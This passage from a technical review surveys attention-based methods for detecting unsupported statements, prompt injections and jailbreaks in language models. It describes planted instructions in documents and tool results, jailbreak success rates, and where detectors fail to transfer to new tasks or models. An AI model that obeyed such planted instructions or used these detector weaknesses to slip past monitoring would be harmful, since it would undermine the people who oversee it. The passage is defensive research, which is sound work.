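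A researcher can also test a prompt's influence without touching the attention weights. Rescoring takes a finished answer, feeds it to the model after two different prompts by teacher forcing, and compares the probabilities of its tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) defines the difference for an answer $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ to a question $x$ as

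$$\Phi = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde C, x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $C$ is the original context, $\tilde C$ is the changed one, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. Each term shows how much the change affects one token.

Suppose the assistant's reply gives thirty days and then the last date for the return. "30" has a probability of 0.90 under the original policy and 0.02 under a fourteen-day policy. The date has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, and the other tokens are unaffected. The two terms are 3.81 and 0.29, so nearly all of the influence is on "30". Their sum, $\Phi$, is 4.1, which means the whole reply is 60 times as likely under the original policy.

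The date's term is small partly because the comparison keeps "30" in place under both policies, so it leaves out any influence relayed through the text. To include that influence, the researcher must change the policy and let the model write a new answer. The difference between the two results indicates how much depends on this relay.

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) uses a simpler version for stories that people write together with a language model. It measures a passage's surprisal under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the preceding story, and averages over tokens so that passages of different lengths are comparable. But removing the whole context takes away the topic, style and language along with any particular instruction, so replacing "thirty" with "fourteen" is a much better test of whether the model uses the return period.

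Rescoring also works on a larger scale. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) represents each combination of model and prompt by the probabilities it gives to a collection of responses. Changing the prompt shifted these probabilities, and the shift helped predict how much task scores would change. The combined effect of two prompt changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

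Rescoring doesn't change the model's computation, so it avoids the objection to artificial attention weights. It works with any model that returns the probabilities of a supplied text, including hybrid models with layers that have no attention matrix. But it can't show which heads or steps carried the information. So it makes sense to rescore first, and to block or boost attention only if the prompt turns out to matter.

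### Null results, broken models and real effects

If the answer doesn't change, the segment may not matter, or the intervention may have failed. If the answer does change, the cause may be the segment's content or general damage from the intervention. The checks described above give different results in each of these cases.

| | Attention mass on the segment | Predicted output | Same change to a control segment | Rest of the text |
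|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed intervention | Hardly moves | No change | No change | Normal |
| Null result | Moves as intended | No change | No change | Normal |
| Broken model | May or may not move | Changes, often unpredictably | Similar change | Repetition, empty answers or poor predictions |
| Real effect | Moves as intended | Changes as predicted | Little or no change | Normal |

Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) encountered three of these patterns in *Concept-Grounded Attention*. To help a small Flan-T5 model answer questions, they added a learned bias between tokens that referred to related concepts. The model gave relevant concepts 2.758 times as much attention as distractors with the bias switched on, and 2.759 times as much with it switched off. The preference came from the original model, so a plot of the modified model alone would have wrongly suggested that the bias was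 responsible.

The intervention failed because the bias averaged only 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.3. Duggal and colleagues then multiplied the bias by up to 10,000.

| Strength of the bias | Attention ratio | Answers changed, out of 200 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2.759 | – | 0.188 |
| 1 | 2.758 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 2.648 | 9 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 2.257 | 122 | 0.157 |
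| 10,000 | 2.445 | 136 | 0.111 |

The ratio never rose above its starting value, and the answers got worse, so the bias was disrupting the model without directing its attention to the relevant concepts. If the experiment had included only the strongest setting, the 136 changed answers might have looked like evidence that the bias controlled the model.

Another of their modifications let the model attend to a separate list of concepts, and its F1 score fell to 0.006. The cause was an extra normalisation step that rescaled the vectors passed to later layers, not the concepts themselves. When the researchers closed the gate that let the concept information in, the score was still only 0.003. After they removed the normalisation step, the untrained module reproduced the original answers exactly. Any intervention should be checked at zero strength, where the output must be the same as without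 it.

Training the repaired module raised the F1 score from 0.188 to 0.221. When Duggal and colleagues trained and tested it with concepts from the wrong questions, the score still reached 0.213. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional trainable parameters. The concepts themselves could account for only about 0.008, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Interpreting a null result also requires a measure more sensitive than the final answer, which can stay the same while its probability shifts. Duggal and colleagues therefore compared the change in the model's output scores with the score gap between its two most likely tokens. The median change was 0.006 and the median gap was 0.93, which explains why the original bias changed no answers.

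Even a clean null result applies only to the path that the researcher blocked. The assistant can read the return period from the policy or from its own "30", so the researcher has to block both at once before concluding that the date doesn't depend on the return period.

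## Detecting statements the source does not support

A contextual hallucination is a statement that departs from the supplied text even though that text contains the correct facts. For example, a customer support assistant produces one if the returns policy it was given allows 30 days and it writes "60". An invented condition, such as a requirement to keep the box, also counts. Researchers usually count a statement as unsupported if the source doesn't contain it, even if it is true.

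A model that attends little to its source seems more likely to contradict it, so attention weights may help detect unsupported statements. Detectors trained on these weights can work well on texts like those they were trained on, but their accuracy often drops sharply on other texts or models.

### How Lookback Lens works

Lookback Lens is the detector for which Chuang and colleagues devised the lookback ratio, their comparison of attention per prompt token with attention per generated token. At each generated token, it calculates one ratio per head, or 1,024 ratios for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. It then averages each head's ratio over a span of text, which gives a list of 1,024 numbers, $\bar v$. A logistic classifier turns this list into a probability:

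$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar v + b).$$

Training chooses the constant $b$ and the list $w$, which contains one coefficient per head. As before, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

To get training examples, the researchers had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages, which it found in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers. On 70 summaries that people also checked, its judgments agreed with theirs 97% of the time.

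The table gives the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the percent chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of one supported and one unsupported span. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. The comparison detector used the model's residual-stream vectors (its hidden states) after layer 28.

| Training task and type of span | Lookback Lens, same task | Lookback Lens, other task | Hidden states, same task | Hidden states, other task |
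|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, marked spans | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 83.6 |
| Summaries, marked spans | 88.8 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Questions, 8-token windows | 87.1 | 66.1 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Summaries, 8-token windows | 85.3 | 66.0 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

In the test with marked spans, the detector was given the start and end of each span from the labels. Nobody has that information when a model is in use, so the test with windows is more realistic. A window counts as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported. In this test, Lookback Lens misranked about one in three pairs of supported and unsupported windows on a new task. The hidden-state detector did better than Lookback Lens on the task it was trained on, but worse on the new one.

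Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to steer the model. Attention at a single step can't help choose between candidate words, because the model computes it before choosing one. They therefore had the model write eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that Lookback Lens rated highest and repeated the process. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Steering with hidden-state detectors gave 47.5% to 48.9%, so generating more candidates was not enough alone. On question answering, the gain was smaller (71.2% to 74.2%), and steering with hidden-state detectors produced most of it too.

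### Why many heads can succeed where one curve fails

A plot of the average lookback ratio weights every head equally, so it can hide differences that a classifier detects. Suppose that when a statement is unsupported, one head's ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and another's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Their average is 0.5 in both cases. A logistic classifier with coefficients of 10 and −10 and a constant of −2 gives the supported statement a 0.88 probability of being supported and the unsupported one 0.12.

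Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, found something similar in Llama-2-7B using a slightly different ratio, the share of attention that goes to previous tokens. On HaluEval, a collection of questions for testing factual accuracy, the ratios for right and wrong answers largely overlapped when plotted by head and by layer. A classifier trained on the ratios still recognised 75% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones.

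Models may sometimes pay more attention to the source when they make a statement it does not support. *HaloProbe* (2026) examined vision-language models that mention objects missing from a picture. In the first ten layers, attention to the image hardly differed between real and invented objects. In the last ten, it was sometimes higher for the invented ones. A detector that flagged only low attention to the image would miss those cases.

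A classifier that weights each head separately can also learn accidental cues. The lookback ratio changes as an answer grows, even when a head's attention pattern stays the same. If unsupported statements tend to come late in an answer, the classifier can score well by recognising how far into the answer a statement appears.

### Errors that are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unsupported spans are, but a detector's warnings are less useful when those spans are rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unsupported spans and 10% of supported ones. If half of all spans are unsupported, 89% of its warnings are correct. If only 2% are unsupported, 14% of its warnings are correct.

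Training can also fail when errors are rare. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, tested Lookback Lens on RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses from six language models with the unsupported passages marked. They ran each response through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the detector used that model's attention weights to classify individual tokens. With eight-token windows, the F1 score (here out of 100) was 20.5 for question answering, 0.6 for descriptions of businesses based on structured records, and 0 for summaries. They found that the detector had overfitted the majority class, so it labelled nearly everything as supported.

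This result does not necessarily mean that the tokens were ranked badly, because F1 also depends on the threshold for raising a warning. A detector that never reaches the threshold scores 0 even if it ranks the tokens well. A lower threshold, or training that gives more weight to the rare class, might have raised the score somewhat.

The paper's own method uses only attention within the output text. For each output token, it measures how much attention the token receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token spreads its own attention. A small transformer then labels all the tokens together, so that neighbouring labels are consistent. The method's best versions scored 56.3 on questions, 55.3 on business descriptions and 44.5 on summaries. Llama fine-tuned to find unsupported passages scored 59.7, 50.4 and 41.6.

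In one example, an article said that US national parks would waive their fees on one Saturday and Sunday, but the summary said entry would be free "on April 18-19 and 25-26". The new method flagged everything in that phrase except "on", while the fine-tuned model flagged nothing.

The new method also uses a more powerful classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that attention within the output is the better signal. That attention depends partly on attention to the source, since output tokens gain whatever attention the prompt loses.

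### What else the detector may be picking up

The lookback ratio counts the whole prompt as context. *AggTruth* (2025) argues that including the system prompt and the user's question may make the detector less robust when the input changes. The context also includes any attention sink at the first token.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) presents SinkProbe, a detector based on attention sinks. For each attention head, SinkProbe calculates the average attention each token receives from later tokens and keeps only the few highest values, without recording which tokens they belong to. A logistic classifier then uses these values to detect hallucinations. SinkProbe beat all the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets, but the margins were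 small. Its average AUROC was about 82, against 81 for Lookback Lens.

Much of that signal came from a small share of the inputs. When the researchers penalised the classifier for using many inputs, it kept only 1% to 4% of them. The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt and was probably the start token, but lower-ranked tokens were often in the answer.

Several of those datasets contain mathematics problems or trivia questions with no source text. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) likewise adapted Lookback Lens to detect factual errors, calculating separate ratios for the system prompt, the question, the marker that opens the reply and the earlier output. The detector worked on four models with up to 70 billion parameters, although a hidden-state detector had a slightly higher average F1 score on three of them. If these ratios can reveal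 errors when there is no source, they must reflect more than neglect of a source. They may partly reflect how difficult the question is for the model.

The text of an answer can also reveal its label. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, examined HaluBench, a benchmark that combines six datasets. In the largest, HaluEval's ready-made answers, correct answers were mostly short names and wrong ones long sentences, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 97.0. On the whole benchmark, a classifier given only the words of the answer, without the source, reached 84.2. The researchers removed most of this cue by matching HaluEval's right and wrong answers for length. A detector's score on unfiltered data of this kind is poor evidence that it checks answers against a source.

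### New subjects and new readers

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out that Lookback Lens needs labelled examples and works best with all heads from all layers. Labels from one kind of text may not be enough for another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on lookback ratios from news summaries was 83% accurate on other news summaries, 66% on questions about supplied documents and 54% on HaluEval.

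Volodichev and colleagues repeated the transfer test on the six sources in their filtered benchmark, using a simpler variant of Lookback Lens that averages the ratios of at most ten selected heads. Its mean AUROC was 66 on the source used to choose the heads and 51 on the other five. With heads chosen on questions about Covid, it scored 31 on RAGTruth, which is worse than guessing, so the relationship between the ratio and support had reversed. A full classifier using all heads might have transferred better. RAUQ, an attention-based method that needs no labels, averaged 66.

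The main experiments in the same work used attention differently: a small Qwen3 model reads the source and the finished answer, and a classifier uses the model's internal signals to check the answer. The Qwen3 model need not have written the answer, so outsiders can check answers from a closed model whose weights they can't see. The researchers trained separate classifiers for three benchmarks and four Qwen3 model sizes, and tested whether attention improved on hidden states or token probabilities. Attention significantly raised the F1 score in 6 of the 12 combinations and never significantly lowered it.

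They also made the measurement more efficient with code that calculates attention statistics alongside FlashAttention, without storing the full attention matrix. For the 8-billion-parameter reader, collecting the statistics used by five published detectors added 16% to processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The code works only on complete responses, so it can't yet interrupt a model partway through an answer.

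### Moving a detector to another model

A detector with one coefficient per head is also hard to transfer between models, because head 13 of layer 30 may do a different job in each. Chuang and colleagues transferred Lookback Lens from LLaMA-2-7B to the 13B version by fitting a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024. With marked spans, the transferred detector scored 73.5 on summaries and 78.2 on questions, compared with 84.0 and 84.3 for detectors trained on the 13B model. In each case, the training examples came from the other task. The two models belong to the same family, which probably helped the transfer.

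In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared two models from different families, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models described a restaurant as open from Monday to Sunday, although the supplied record showed it closed on Mondays. At the unsupported word "Sunday", the researchers correlated each head's lookback ratio in one model with that of the head in the same position in the other, and the result was only 0.04. Across 104 unsupported words that the models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. The models may still have heads that do similar jobs, but not in the same positions.

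The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore built a monitor, LEMON, whose score doesn't depend on that order. It represents the text as a network with one point for the entire prompt and one for each group of eight output tokens. The links carry the attention weights of every head. Because the prompt is a single point, the network doesn't record which sentence of the source the model attended to. LEMON passes information along the links, treats all heads in a layer alike and averages over heads and layers at the end. It also ignores the absolute numbering of layers, but their order affects the model's output, so this is an assumption rather than an exact symmetry.

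One version of LEMON mixes information between heads and layers, and the other applies the same function to each head separately. The researchers trained both on five models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. They also applied the trained monitors to ten other models that answered questions without a source. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse, they again trained on five models and tested on the sixth. The table gives the average AUROC.

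| Monitor | Unsupported statements, 6 models | Errors without a source, 10 models | Jailbreaks, 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON, heads separate | 69.4 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| LEMON, heads mixed | 67.8 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Token probabilities | 59.8 | 53.8 | – |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 57.1 | – | – |
| Lookback Lens | 51.5 | – | – |
| Hidden states | 51.4 | – | 47.2 |
| Attention to instructions | – | – | 58.5 |

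The tests cover 16 models and six datasets, counting the three tasks of RAGTruth separately. LEMON clearly transfers better than the alternatives, but it still ranks about three pairs in ten wrongly when detecting unsupported statements. The jailbreak monitor reads only the prompt and predicts, before the model answers, whether the attack will succeed. All the attacks ended with the same machine-optimised string of characters, so the results may not extend to other kinds of jailbreak.

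LEMON's input includes the probability of each output token as well as attention. Without those probabilities, the version that processes heads separately scored 65.6 on unsupported statements. A related model with the probabilities but no attention network scored 64.5, so either source of information alone was nearly as good as both together. Replacing the order-independent functions with ordinary ones reduced the mixed version's score from 67.8 to 58.7, which is good evidence that the treatment of heads matters.

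Some of the labels are unreliable. Another language model labelled the responses of three of the six models, and an audit of 90 responses found that this labelling model often flagged supported statements as unsupported. In one case, it flagged a restaurant's location in Santa Barbara, although the record named the city.

LEMON can score an answer while the model writes it, so an operator could stop a response once an error seems likely. On Llama-2-13B, monitoring added 6% to 8% to the generation time, including the slowdown from switching to eager attention. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, and the slowdown could be greater for long contexts.

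### From a warning to a cause

When a detector works, attention and errors are statistically related in the texts tested, but several explanations fit this relationship equally well. The model may have made mistakes because it attended too little to the source. An ambiguous returns policy might both scatter the assistant's attention and lead it to the wrong figure. The error might also come first. If the assistant writes "60 days from the date of purchase", a detector that averages over the phrase includes attention at many steps after "60", which can't have caused the wrong number.

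Detectors that use a separate model's attention give even less direct evidence of what caused an error. Ogasa and Arase detected errors by GPT-4 and other models using the attention of Llama or Qwen, which read the text only after it was finished. That attention may show that the answer fits the source poorly, but it doesn't record what happened inside the model that made the mistake.

Guided decoding chooses between candidate texts without changing how the model attends to the source. It would work with any score that correlates with support, so it doesn't settle the question either. Binkowski and colleagues say their signal is correlational and propose manipulating the sinks to see whether errors become rarer.

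A direct test on the kettle conversation would collect replies in which the detector flagged a wrong return period. The researcher would boost attention to the policy at the step just before the wrong figure, and compare the result with that of an equal boost to the warranty notice. If too little attention to the policy caused the error, only the boost to the policy should make "30" more likely. Repeating the test on wrong figures that the detector missed would show whether it specifically flags errors with this cause.

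## Checking attention to trusted instructions

A chatbot should follow instructions from its operator and its user, and treat everything else in its context as information. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a document, web page or tool result, and the model treats it as an instruction. In the kettle conversation, the returns policy might contain a planted instruction to promise a full refund. Gupta and Tembey point out that the model's architecture has no hard boundary between the policy and the shop's real instructions. Any influence of the planted text has to pass through attention heads, so a shift of attention from the trusted instruction to the document might help detect an injection.

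### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to detect attacks. In Llama 3 8B, they found heads that attended to the original instruction in normal prompts but to the planted one in attacks, and called this the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

Most heads don't show the effect, so the detector has to select the ones that do. The researchers took 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 and made a second copy of each with a simple planted instruction. For each head, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attention mass on the trusted instruction, and kept the head if

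$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}, \qquad k = 4.$$

A head with means of 0.60 and 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups passes, because four standard deviations below the higher mean is 0.40, which is greater than 0.30, four standard deviations above the lower mean. With standard deviations of 0.07, the head fails because these values become 0.32 and 0.38. The rule kept about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector averages the attention mass on the instruction over the selected heads to get a focus score, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

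Attention Tracker takes this measurement at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so software can block a suspicious document before the model answers or calls a tool. LEMON's jailbreak monitor also works at this point. But Attention Tracker's focus score only compares parts of the prompt with each other. It doesn't measure how the model later divides its attention between the prompt and its own output, so it can't track instruction drift within an answer.

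On Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of short text tasks, the detector had an AUROC of 99 to 100 with five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On another set of short prompts, from the company deepset, it scored 97 to 99. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 97 on the first set and 75 on the second. The choice of heads greatly affected the detector's score. With Llama 3 on the deepset prompts, averaging over all heads gave 82.1, $k = 4$ gave 98.6, and $k = 5$, which left about one head, gave 86.9. If the researchers picked $k$ from this comparison, their score is slightly too high, although $k = 3$ did almost as well.

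### From short prompts to agents

Agents that use tools read much longer and messier text than these benchmarks contain. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) tested Attention Tracker on 51 cases from the banking and Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents retrieve data that may contain planted instructions. Kawasaki and Lee treated the user's task as the trusted instruction and the tool result as data, and measured attention when the agent processed the result containing the planted text.

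They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues but corrected the code, which had miscounted the lengths of segments and, in most of the models, added the start token twice. The extra token had shifted every later position by one. They also kept a detail of the code that differs from the published formula. The code divides the attention mass on the instruction by the combined mass on instruction and data:

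$$f = \frac{M_{\text{instruction}}}{M_{\text{instruction}} + M_{\text{data}}}.$$

This excludes formatting tokens and, in most cases, the attention sink.

Kawasaki and Lee also proposed a classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head. It multiplies each head's score $f$ by a weight and adds up the results. Leaving out a small correction for stability, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{normal}}}.$$

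Suppose attacks lower one head's mean score from 0.8 to 0.6 and raise another's from 0.3 to 0.4, and all standard deviations are 0.1. The weights are −10 and 5. The weighted total is −6.5 for a typical normal prompt and −4 for a typical attack, so higher totals are more suspicious. Attention Tracker would discard the first head because its score falls too little compared with the spread, and the second because its score rises.

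The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. InjecAgent contains tool results, and LLMail-Inject contains emails to a simulated assistant. For the columns marked "synthetic", the researchers fitted the detectors to simple generated sentences like those of Hung and colleagues. For the others, they used training examples from the dataset being tested.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
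|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 97 | 95 | 98 | 92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 89 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
| InjecAgent | 72 | 83 | 95 | 94 |
| AgentDojo | 57 | 62 | 62 | 94 |

The heads selected on synthetic sentences still worked on short prompts and worked fairly well on emails, but on AgentDojo they were little better than guessing. Selecting new heads from AgentDojo examples barely helped Attention Tracker but raised AttnDA's score from 62 to 94. The agents' attention therefore contained a usable signal that Attention Tracker's rule did not detect.

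The weights suggest why. In Qwen2-1.5B, attacks lowered attention to the instruction in nearly all the heads that mattered on the deepset prompts and the emails. On AgentDojo, 42% of heads shifted towards the instruction under attack, and these heads held 27% of the total squared weight. Attention Tracker excludes all such heads. The weights learned from AgentDojo also had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets, compared with 0.80 between two resamples of the AgentDojo data. A loss of attention to the user's task, drawn away by the attacker's text, therefore doesn't describe these agents well.

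AttnDA doesn't always transfer well to new datasets. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three datasets, it scored only 62 to 65 on AgentDojo. Across all 12 pairings of different training and test sets, it averaged 79, compared with 75 for Attention Tracker and 58 for a classifier based on the last layer's hidden states. Attention transferred better than hidden states, as in the work on unsupported statements, but an operator would still need labelled examples from the kind of agent they want to monitor.

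The experiments provide less evidence about whether a threshold transfers, because AUROC is calculated without choosing one. In Llama 3 8B, the focus scores of normal and attacked AgentDojo cases largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them. On the emails, where the ranking was good, a threshold chosen on short prompts might still have been too high or too low.

The test sets also have weaknesses. AgentDojo has so few cases that the 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 94 runs from 84 to 100, although that still excludes Attention Tracker's 62. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 normal cases. Another language model made the normal emails in LLMail-Inject by removing the planted text from attack emails, so they may differ from the attacks in length as well as content.

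### Planted instructions that work and those that fail

A detector may flag a planted instruction that the model does not follow, or miss one that the model follows. Gupta and Tembey therefore compared five internal signals separately on successful and failed attacks. They tested two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. They used another language model to classify whether each response carried out the planted instruction, and counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

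Besides Attention Tracker, the comparison included *PIShield* (2025), which trains a probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token to distinguish clean prompts from prompts with planted instructions. The exposure probe has a similar aim, but Gupta and Tembey trained it on agents' tool results. The role probe measures whether the model represents the planted text as if it were a system message. The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, translates internal vectors into words the model is disposed to produce, and a classifier then checks those words for concepts such as "injection" or "fraud". This signal also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't block a response before it begins.

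The table gives AUROCs against the harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 79.4 | 94.9 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 88.7 | 63.6 |
| Exposure probe | 83.6 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| Role probe | 70.7 | 82.2 | 63.1 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| Jacobian lens | 81.1 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 51.9 | 78.8 |
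| PIShield | 79.3 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 82.1 | 98.0 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at identifying successful attacks in both models, but it was mediocre on attacks overall. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack is easy for the model both to recognise and to refuse, so a probe that detects this recognition does best on attacks that fail. To obey a planted instruction, the model has to use it when forming its response, and attention at the last prompt token is close to that step.

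*BASIS* (2026) supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. According to Gupta and Tembey, its probe for detecting injections had an AUROC of 100 across six models, but scored only 70.7 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained to predict success scored 95.3.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the association between attention and success could still come from differences in wording, length or type of attack. They had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all of which contained a similar added passage. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. The gap in attention between successful and failed attacks was just as large on Qwen, so the added passage is unlikely to explain the pattern.

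Their results may help explain the poor scores on AgentDojo, where Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. If the small models did not follow many of the planted instructions, a detector that mainly responds to successful attacks would have had little to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because AttnDA found a strong signal in the same cases. Gupta and Tembey also used single prompts with clearly labelled task and content fields, which makes the measurement easier than in a real agent's history.

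### Attention to rules before and after training

Researchers can also use these measurements to check whether a change that makes a model more obedient also makes it attend more to its rules. Chen and colleagues did this for HIPO, a training method that rewards a model for helping the user as long as its average compliance with the system prompt stays above a set level. They compared Qwen3-1.7B before and after training on 200 test prompts. At the last prompt token, the attention mass on the system prompt rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the mass on the user's message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. These averages cover only the heads in each layer that attended farthest back, which favours the system prompt because it comes first.

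Behaviour changed much more than attention did. On prompts where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, a judge model's rating of compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rating of how well the answer served the user rose from 0.26 to 0.47, even though the user's message received slightly less attention. The attention change of half a percentage point, which may partly reflect a stronger sink at the first token, seems unlikely to account for the whole change in behaviour.

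Chen and colleagues say that attention weights are not strict causal proof, and one of their comparisons also suggests caution. Split-softmax, which directly raises attention to the system prompt, left compliance in the same model almost unchanged at 0.57 and reduced the rating for serving the user to 0.21. If HIPO succeeded mainly by raising attention to the system prompt, split-softmax should have produced more of the same benefit. HIPO may instead have taught the model to use the system prompt differently, with the small shift in attention as a by-product. The comparison would be more conclusive if they had also measured how much each method shifted attention.

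*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares putting an instruction in the prompt with putting it in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 was asked for dangerous information. When the prompt ended with "You are a safe assistant", the instruction received little attention late in the reasoning, and the model complied with the request. When "I am a safe assistant" was inserted at the start of the reasoning instead, later reasoning tokens gave it considerably more attention, and the model refused.

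This result comes from a single request and was measured only in the final layer. The model that complied reasoned at length, while the one that refused stopped after a few sentences, so dilution may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use teacher forcing to put the same reasoning after both versions.

The behavioural results are much broader. On XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, three R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding a similar sentence at the start of the reasoning raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 40 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests that the two larger models answered fell by at most 2 points. In a test with unrelated instructions inside the supplied data, a sentence telling the 32-billion-parameter model to ignore them raised the share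 of these instructions it ignored from 34.8% to 50.2%.

These results show that placement matters, but not that attention is the reason. When the researchers combined the safety sentence with a reminder in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model refused about 70% of harmful requests if the sentence came at the start of the reasoning and about 50% if it came later. If attention during the answer were what mattered, the later position should have worked at least as well, because the sentence would be closer to the answer and compete with less text after it. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned for some time in the wrong direction.

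### Keeping the harmful part of a request in view

A model may refuse a plainly harmful request but comply when other text surrounds it. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) examined whether the model attends less to the harmful part in such jailbreaks. For each head, they divided the attention mass on the harmful part in the full prompt by the mass on the same text when it appeared alone. They measured both at the last prompt token, as Attention Tracker does.

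In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 when the surrounding text did not yet jailbreak the model and about 0.3 when it did. The surrounding text had a fixed length in this test, so dilution can't explain the drop. The pattern also appeared in three other models and with two other kinds of jailbreak. Two existing defences that alter the user's text reduced the loss of attention, and stronger settings restored more attention and blocked more jailbreaks. But altering the text could also disable the jailbreak in some other way, and the attention could recover as a result.

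Hu and colleagues then changed the attention directly. Their defence, Attention Sharpening, keeps the total mass on the prompt constant but concentrates it on fewer tokens. If $a_i$ is the weight on prompt token $i$, the new weight is

$$a'_i = M_{\text{prompt}}\,\frac{a_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_j^{1/T}}, \qquad T < 1.$$

If two prompt tokens have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, setting $T = 0.5$ changes them to 0.48 and 0.12. The formula favours whichever tokens already have the most attention, whether or not they belong to the harmful part. In a head with a large attention sink, the sink would gain the most. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening may sometimes focus the model on the surrounding text, and suggest that the model would then miss the harmful request and write something harmless. The defence could therefore work without restoring attention to the harmful part.

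On jailbreaks that had all succeeded against the unprotected models, Attention Sharpening reduced the average success rate to 51%, with rates ranging from 28% for Gemma to 75% for Mistral. It made answers to ordinary requests slightly worse. On 805 everyday instructions, GPT-4 rated the protected models' answers above those of an older model 80.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% without the defence. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on many altered copies of the request, reduced the jailbreak success rate to 29%, but its answers were rated above the older model's only 66.1% of the time.

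*DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) intervenes more selectively. For each head, it compares the average attention per token on the user's core request with that on the surrounding text, once for prompts the model refused and once for prompts it answered. The heads that differ most between the two groups count as sensitive. For a new prompt, a language model identifies the core request, and *DETAM* boosts attention to it only in the sensitive heads.

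Across five kinds of jailbreak, DETAM reduced the success rate from 31.8% to 0.8% in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna-13B, as judged by another model. In the newer Llama 3 8B, the success rate for three difficult kinds of jailbreak fell from 63.3% to 2.6%. Li, Jiang and Wei also report that DETAM compares well with other defences in avoiding refusals of harmless requests (over-defence).

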